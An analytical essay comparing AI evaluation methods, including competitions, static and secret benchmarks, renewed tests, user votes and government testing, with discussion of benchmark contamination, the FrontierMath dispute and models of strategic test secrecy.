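Requiring teams to publish their solutions to win a prize seems worthwhile for a contest that aims to spread methods, even if it keeps some teams out. Without the requirement, NVARC might not have had the ARChitects' program to build on, and Nguyen and Trinh might not have had NVARC's. Not every reluctant team stays out for good, either. MindsAI gave up first prize in 2024 by not publishing, then released its 2025 solution and came third.

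The missing scores matter more in a contest that aims to measure what AI can do. Organisers could score every final entry and reserve the prize money for teams that publish. But a company looking for investors may value an official score more than a $25,000 first prize, so it would have less reason to release anything. Organisers could compromise by publishing the private scores of unreleased entries without naming the teams. Readers would then know how high the best entry scored, and the company would get no publicity from a system that nobody else can inspect.

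## Competitions compared with other ways of testing AI

Most offline competitions leave out the strongest commercial models, so people who want to measure those models need other tests. They can use published questions, secret questions, regularly updated questions, user votes, or tests run by a government laboratory. Competitions are probably better than these methods for comparing ways of building an AI system, but they track the best systems slowly and incompletely.

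### The case for competitions

Sculley and colleagues call competitions the "gold standard" for evaluating generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. Developers can test a spam filter on emails from the same source as its training data, because it only has to handle more emails of the same kind. But people expect a language model to solve problems unlike any it has seen, so Sculley and colleagues conclude that its test questions should not closely resemble its training data.

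One way to keep a test separate from a model's training data is to exclude any question too similar to a training example. Outsiders can't reliably do this for a real model because they rarely know what its developer trained it on. Sculley and colleagues found that every major language model they had tested showed detailed knowledge of Kaggle's standard test sets. Truong and colleagues cite a 2023 case in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy programming-contest problems from before 2021 but none of ten recent ones.

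Many good test questions are hard to answer but easy to check. Once a model has seen the answer, the question no longer shows whether the model could have found it. Sculley and colleagues therefore want to test hundreds or thousands of systems at once, on tasks new to all of them. Organisers would repeat the procedure with new tasks instead of repeating a measurement. In the meantime, many teams working independently on one task provide a partial check on one another's results.

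Sculley and colleagues are present or former Kaggle staff, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Kaggle's owner, Google, also makes the Gemini models. This is a reason to look closely at which objections they answer, though it doesn't make their argument wrong.

### The objections and how well the replies work

A competition's deadline may exclude a better idea that arrives a week later. Sculley and colleagues reply that whenever they combined a contest's submissions, the result was hardly better than the top entries, so the teams had already got nearly everything out of the data. This is good evidence that more work of the same kind would have added little, but it doesn't rule out gains from an idea nobody had yet. In the ARC Prize, the winning score on one kind of puzzle rose from 24 to 91 percent in a year, a rise nobody could have predicted by combining the 2025 entries.

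Another objection is that teams tune their entries to a single metric, though defenders reply that hosts have a strong incentive to choose a good one. In the OpenVaccine contest, teams improved predictions of how fast mRNA vaccines break down by 25 percent within four weeks, and the hosts confirmed that the methods also worked on much longer RNA molecules. But this is one success that the platform's own staff chose to highlight, and in medical imaging the choice of metric has often changed the ranking. A host with a practical problem will notice if the winning program is useless, but nobody gets such a clear signal from a contest meant to measure general reasoning.

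Sculley and colleagues also consider whether the many new benchmarks researchers publish could supply enough fresh tasks, and argue that publishing a static benchmark effectively invalidates it. That seems too strong. A model whose training ended in May can't have learned the answers to questions written in June, so its first result on a new benchmark can be as free of contamination as a contest score. The questions need to be newer than the model, and a competition is only one way to ensure this.

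Some people would replace shared tests with each company's own tests of AI systems on its own work. Sculley and colleagues accept this for specialised uses but argue that if shared tests disappeared, the field would lose common knowledge of why models succeed or fail. They are probably right, and a company can easily use both kinds of test.

Competitions don't offer a good way to compare next month's model with this month's. Their proponents say that each result applies to one point in time and recommend studying many contests together, which may show trends but won't rank two particular models. Organisers can reduce the problem by keeping the private test secret and running later open models on it.

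The paper's list leaves out the most serious objection, that closed models are absent from offline contests. Elsewhere, the paper proposes an industry standard under which companies would agree not to collect test data or train on it. This would help, but testers would have to trust the companies, and the paper's strict rule about sending questions over a network was meant to avoid the need for that trust.

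### Published questions

Anyone can run a static benchmark within hours, including on closed models. But developers can train on the questions, and even an uncontaminated benchmark stops being useful when models get nearly everything right, which can happen quickly. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4 scored 39 percent in November 2023 and GPT-5.2 scored 92 percent two years later, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems*.

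The evidence is mixed on how quickly publishing a test makes it unreliable. *LLM Benchmark Datasets should be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) cites a 13 percent drop in accuracy when a Mistral model was tested on a newly written equivalent of GSM8K. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several mental abilities, ranked 47 model configurations almost identically on its public and private questions, with a correlation of about 0.97. No model did conspicuously better on the public questions, but these may have been too new for developers to have trained on them.

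*MCP-Atlas* (2026), which tests how well models use software tools, has 500 public and 500 private tasks. Most models did better on the public ones. OpenAI's models scored 8.4 points higher on average, Anthropic's 4.8 and open-source models 3.8, while the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 scored 0.8 points lower. If the public tasks were simply easier, all models should have scored higher on them by roughly the same amount. But chance could explain some of the differences. For a model that solves 60 percent of the tasks, chance alone gives the gap a standard error of about three points, and it tends to affect one company's models in similar ways. The paper sensibly treats the pattern as a reason to investigate, not as proof of contamination.

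Treating every published test as spoiled is therefore a safe rule, but it exaggerates how quickly scores become misleading.

### Secret questions and the FrontierMath dispute

An evaluator can instead keep the questions secret and run each model itself. The research organisation Epoch AI does this with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written by experts. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, only 12 of the 338 problems are public. A model can reason, run short Python programs and use up to a million tokens per problem. It then submits a program that returns its answer, and software can grade that answer.

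Epoch can test a closed model soon after its release, but must send the problems to the model's developer. ARC Prize requires contracts that offer some protection, but *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, can use such contracts only where a company offers them.

OpenAI already had most of the problems in the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to most of the solutions. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying, and Epoch admitted that it should have informed them better. In a reply quoted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch added that OpenAI had agreed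 verbally not to train on the material.

Epoch AI withheld some FrontierMath problems or solutions from OpenAI, so outsiders can look for signs that OpenAI's access to the rest helped its models. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* report results for the original version of the test. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems.

| Model | Problems | Solved, where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved, where it did not |
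|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, OpenAI's models did better on the problems that OpenAI had not seen. Training on the other problems would have the opposite effect, but the unseen problems may have been easier. In Tiers 1–3, the models did ten points worse on the problems whose solutions Epoch had withheld, but there were only 53 of these, so the gap has a standard error of about 7.5 points. The results therefore show no clear advantage for OpenAI, but they don't rule out a moderate one. Running other companies' models on both groups would be a better check, because it would show how much the groups differ in difficulty.

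Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, together 42 percent of the test. Scores on the old version had been the main public measure of AI's ability in advanced mathematics, and few outsiders had been able to check the answer key. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes releasing results question by question, with controlled access and a way for outsiders to report flaws.

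The corrected Tier 4 was useful for only about three months. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 98 percent on it.

A model can also find helpful material while taking a secret test. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that had defeated every earlier model, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author had not known about the paper. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, count material found during a test as a separate threat, which a private test set does not remove, and want testers to record it with each score. A mathematician would be praised for finding the same paper, so finding it invalidates the result only if the test is meant to measure unaided reasoning rather than research.

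Scores from the same evaluator may not be comparable over time. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI raised the token limit tenfold in November 2025 and reran only some recent models. When Epoch tested xAI's Grok 4, connection errors affected 8 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, and Epoch generally marked those problems wrong. xAI paid for that evaluation, though Epoch says it would have published any result.

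### Questions that change

LiveBench takes its questions from recent news, scientific papers and similar sources, and keeps the newest ones private. Sculley and colleagues say the questions change weekly, while a later Stanford paper says monthly. The operators can publish questions after replacing them, so outsiders can at least check how the test used to work.

Replacing questions makes contamination less likely, but operators have to rerun a few old models on each new set to check whether it is harder than the last. They also need a steady source of suitable material. ArxivRollBench, described in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025), takes its material from six months of new research papers. Models have to put sentences back in order, fill gaps or predict what comes next. Software can easily produce such questions, but doing well on them is rather different from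 doing research.

Companies use the same approach internally. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have already seen these old flaws, so it built another version of the test from flaws of the previous three months. This is a sensible check, but outsiders can't repeat it.

Unsolved problems are another source of fresh questions, and testers can publish them safely because nobody has the answers yet. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* uses 68 mathematical conjectures that were open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a system in which a computer checks every step. GPT-6 Astra scored 3 percent, or two problems. Each attempt may cost up to $300, so testing one model on all 68 can cost up to $20,400. According to Epoch AI, people have since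 solved 17 of the 68, with or without AI. Later models may learn those solutions from the internet, so a quarter of the test could soon need replacing.

### Votes on paired answers

On Chatbot Arena, visitors write their own questions, so the operators never run out of new ones and can include closed models. But comparing similar models takes many votes. About 50 direct votes between two models would distinguish a 100-point rating lead from a tie, but a ten-point lead, which corresponds to winning 51.4 percent of the votes, would take about 4,800.

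Votes also measure what visitors like, which may differ from what is correct. Sculley and colleagues point out that visitors can't judge answers that require specialised knowledge or days of checking, and that the result depends on who visits the site. They argue that competitions are better because organisers can have experts write the test cases. This is convincing for medicine or advanced mathematics. But a company building a general chatbot may want to know what ordinary visitors prefer, so votes may suit it, provided that developers can't publish only their luckiest or most flattering variant.

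### Government tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested face-recognition software for many years. Companies submit their programs, and NIST runs them on images that it keeps secret, often even after the test. It publishes error rates and has reported differences between demographic groups. In their position paper on private benchmarks, Truong and colleagues attribute the test's good reputation to NIST's neutrality, clear procedures and large datasets.

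NIST's arrangement combines the secrecy of a code competition with access to commercial products. Companies accept it partly because they don't have to publish their programs. Developers of large language models would probably be more reluctant, since their models are worth far more and need much more hardware.

Governments can also test a model remotely before its release. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) mention the UK AI Security Institute's agreements with developers for such testing in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*. This gives the developer time to fix problems before the public can use the model. But when access is voluntary, the developer can influence how long testers have and which version they see. A government may also have reasons to keep the results secret, so outsiders may learn little about how the model performed.

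### The methods side by side

The ratings in this table are judgements about typical cases. A badly run competition can be worse than a good static benchmark on any of these points.

| Method | Freshness | Secrecy | Repeatability by outsiders | Closed models | Cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline competition with new tasks | high | high | partial, using released entries | rarely | high | months |
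| Static benchmark | high at first, then falling | none | high | yes | low | hours to days |
| Private test | falls with use | medium, because questions go to developers | low | yes | high to build, moderate per model | days |
| Regularly renewed test | high | medium | good for old questions | yes | continuous | days |
| Votes on paired answers | high | no fixed questions to hide | low | yes | continuous, with many volunteers | days to weeks |
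| Government test | depends on the tasks | high offline, medium over a network | low | yes, by agreement | high | weeks to months |

### How much an evaluator should reveal

Evaluators also have to decide how much of a test to keep secret. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2026) treats this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator wants models to be good at everything that matters to society but has tests for only some of it. The developer wants a high score and may know about tasks the evaluator doesn't.

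Suppose that mathematics accounts for 40 percent of what matters, and programming and medical advice for 30 percent each, but the evaluator has no medical test. If the evaluator publishes its tests, the developer trains for mathematics and programming and ignores medicine. If the evaluator says only that it will draw a task at random from a secret collection, the developer has to prepare for everything that might be in there, including medicine if it suspects a medical test.

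Truong and colleagues prove that the resulting loss to society is at most

4 × B × D

where B is the largest difference in score that any two models can have on one task. D measures how far the developer's beliefs about the test are from what really matters, and is half the sum of the absolute differences. If the developer expects mathematics, programming and medicine with probabilities of 40, 40 and 20 percent, D is 0.1 and the loss is at most 0.4B. The loss can never exceed B anyway, so the formula guarantees nothing once D reaches 0.25.

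The benefit of secrecy depends on the developer thinking the test covers more than it does. A company that correctly guesses that the test has no medical questions has no reason to train for them. The evaluator also can't confirm that the secrecy worked without a medical test.

A score based on one random task is also too noisy for a leaderboard. Drawing k tasks reduces the variance of the score to about σ²/k, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores on single tasks. But in the model the developer sees the tasks after each round and learns what the evaluator tends to ask. If there are N possible tasks and the developer has seen m of them, the limit on the loss becomes

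4 × B × m/(m + N)

If there are N = 400 possible tasks and m is the number used so far, the fraction m/(m + N) after ten rounds is 20 percent with ten tasks per round and about 5 percent with two. But using fewer tasks makes each round's score less precise. If the tasks are yes-or-no questions that a model gets right half the time, the standard error of each round's score is 16 percentage points with ten questions and 35 with two.

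The evaluator can escape this trade-off by finding out what its test lacks, for instance from users' complaints, and changing the mix of tasks. If ρ is the share of the mix that it changes each round, Truong and colleagues recommend drawing

k = σρN/(√(ρN) − σ)

tasks. For 400 yes-or-no questions and a share of 10 percent, this gives between three and four questions per round, far too few to rank anybody. The formula gives score variance and lost social value equal weight, which is an arbitrary choice. It makes more sense when each "task" is a whole benchmark, as the model allows. The general lesson is more useful than the number: an evaluator that renews its test faster can afford to reveal more of it.

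Truong and colleagues tested the model on data from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They used the results of 48 AI systems on 13,542 questions to estimate eight underlying skills, then simulated an evaluator that knew about only four of them. When the evaluator published its tasks, the simulated developer neglected the other four skills, however many tasks it saw. When the tasks were secret and random, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough practice tasks came close to the best result for society. Over 200 rounds, the benefit shrank as tasks leaked, unless the evaluator kept correcting its test. The worst policy was to reveal many tasks and renew them slowly, which Truong and colleagues say many benchmarks do by default.

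Only the questions in this experiment were realistic. The developer behaved as the theory assumes, so the experiment can't show whether real companies respond to secrecy by training more broadly.

Another simulation, by several of the same researchers, suggests that keeping tests private can sometimes make scores a worse guide to customer satisfaction. Dave and colleagues had language models play the strategy teams of six AI companies, and compared benchmark scores with the satisfaction of simulated customers. Moving from public to private tests narrowed the gap between the two on ten of 13 benchmarks but widened it on three. On a test of clinical reasoning, for example, the private version gave less weight to medical knowledge and more to general reasoning, which the companies were already good at, so scores rose although customers were no better served.

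Dave and colleagues had built this difference between public and hidden tests into the simulation, and the consistent pattern disappeared when they removed it. They present the result as a hypothesis, but it is still a good reason to publish what a secret test is supposed to measure and to check that it measures this. In their position paper, Truong and colleagues give the example of the SAT, the American university entrance test. Its questions are secret, but the College Board publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

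A competition that uses its test only once largely avoids the trade-off between noise and leakage. It can score entries on hundreds of tasks at once, because what the teams learn about those tasks won't matter afterwards.

### Which method suits which question

No study seems to have compared all these methods on the same systems, so the following recommendations are judgements.

A competition is a good way to compare training methods if all teams have the same base model, data limits and hardware. Excluding commercial models doesn't matter much here, since the question is which method works better under equal conditions. Organisers should repeat the training of the leading entries several times, because one lucky run can make a method look better than it is.

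Anyone tracking the best models needs results within days, which standing tests can provide. On 9 September 2026, for example, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that on its index of general ability, the new GPT-6 Astra equalled Claude Fable 5.1 at about 40 percent of the cost per task. A sensible combination would be a few private or regularly renewed tests, plus votes if user preference matters. A model that leads on only one of them may do so because that test is contaminated or happens to suit it.

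An independent evaluator should check a company's claims about its own model, using questions the company has never seen. The evaluator should test the version customers can buy, and should publish the settings used. When Epoch compared its FrontierMath results with OpenAI's reported results for o3, it said the difference might be due to better software around the model, more computing, or a different selection of problems. A claim can therefore be accurate and still not describe what a customer will get. The company can pay for the test, but it should have no say in whether the results are published.

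A public competition would be a bad way to test an ability that is dangerous to publicise, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon. It would reward thousands of people for improving the ability, and a rule requiring open-source entries would distribute the result. A government laboratory or a trusted contractor should run the test in secret, with access to the model before its developer adds safeguards. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability before adding safeguards. Other experts should review the method confidentially, because outsiders can't check it. But danger alone doesn't rule out a competition. DARPA held its cybersecurity contest in public, and finding and repairing flaws helps defenders even though attackers need some of the same skills.
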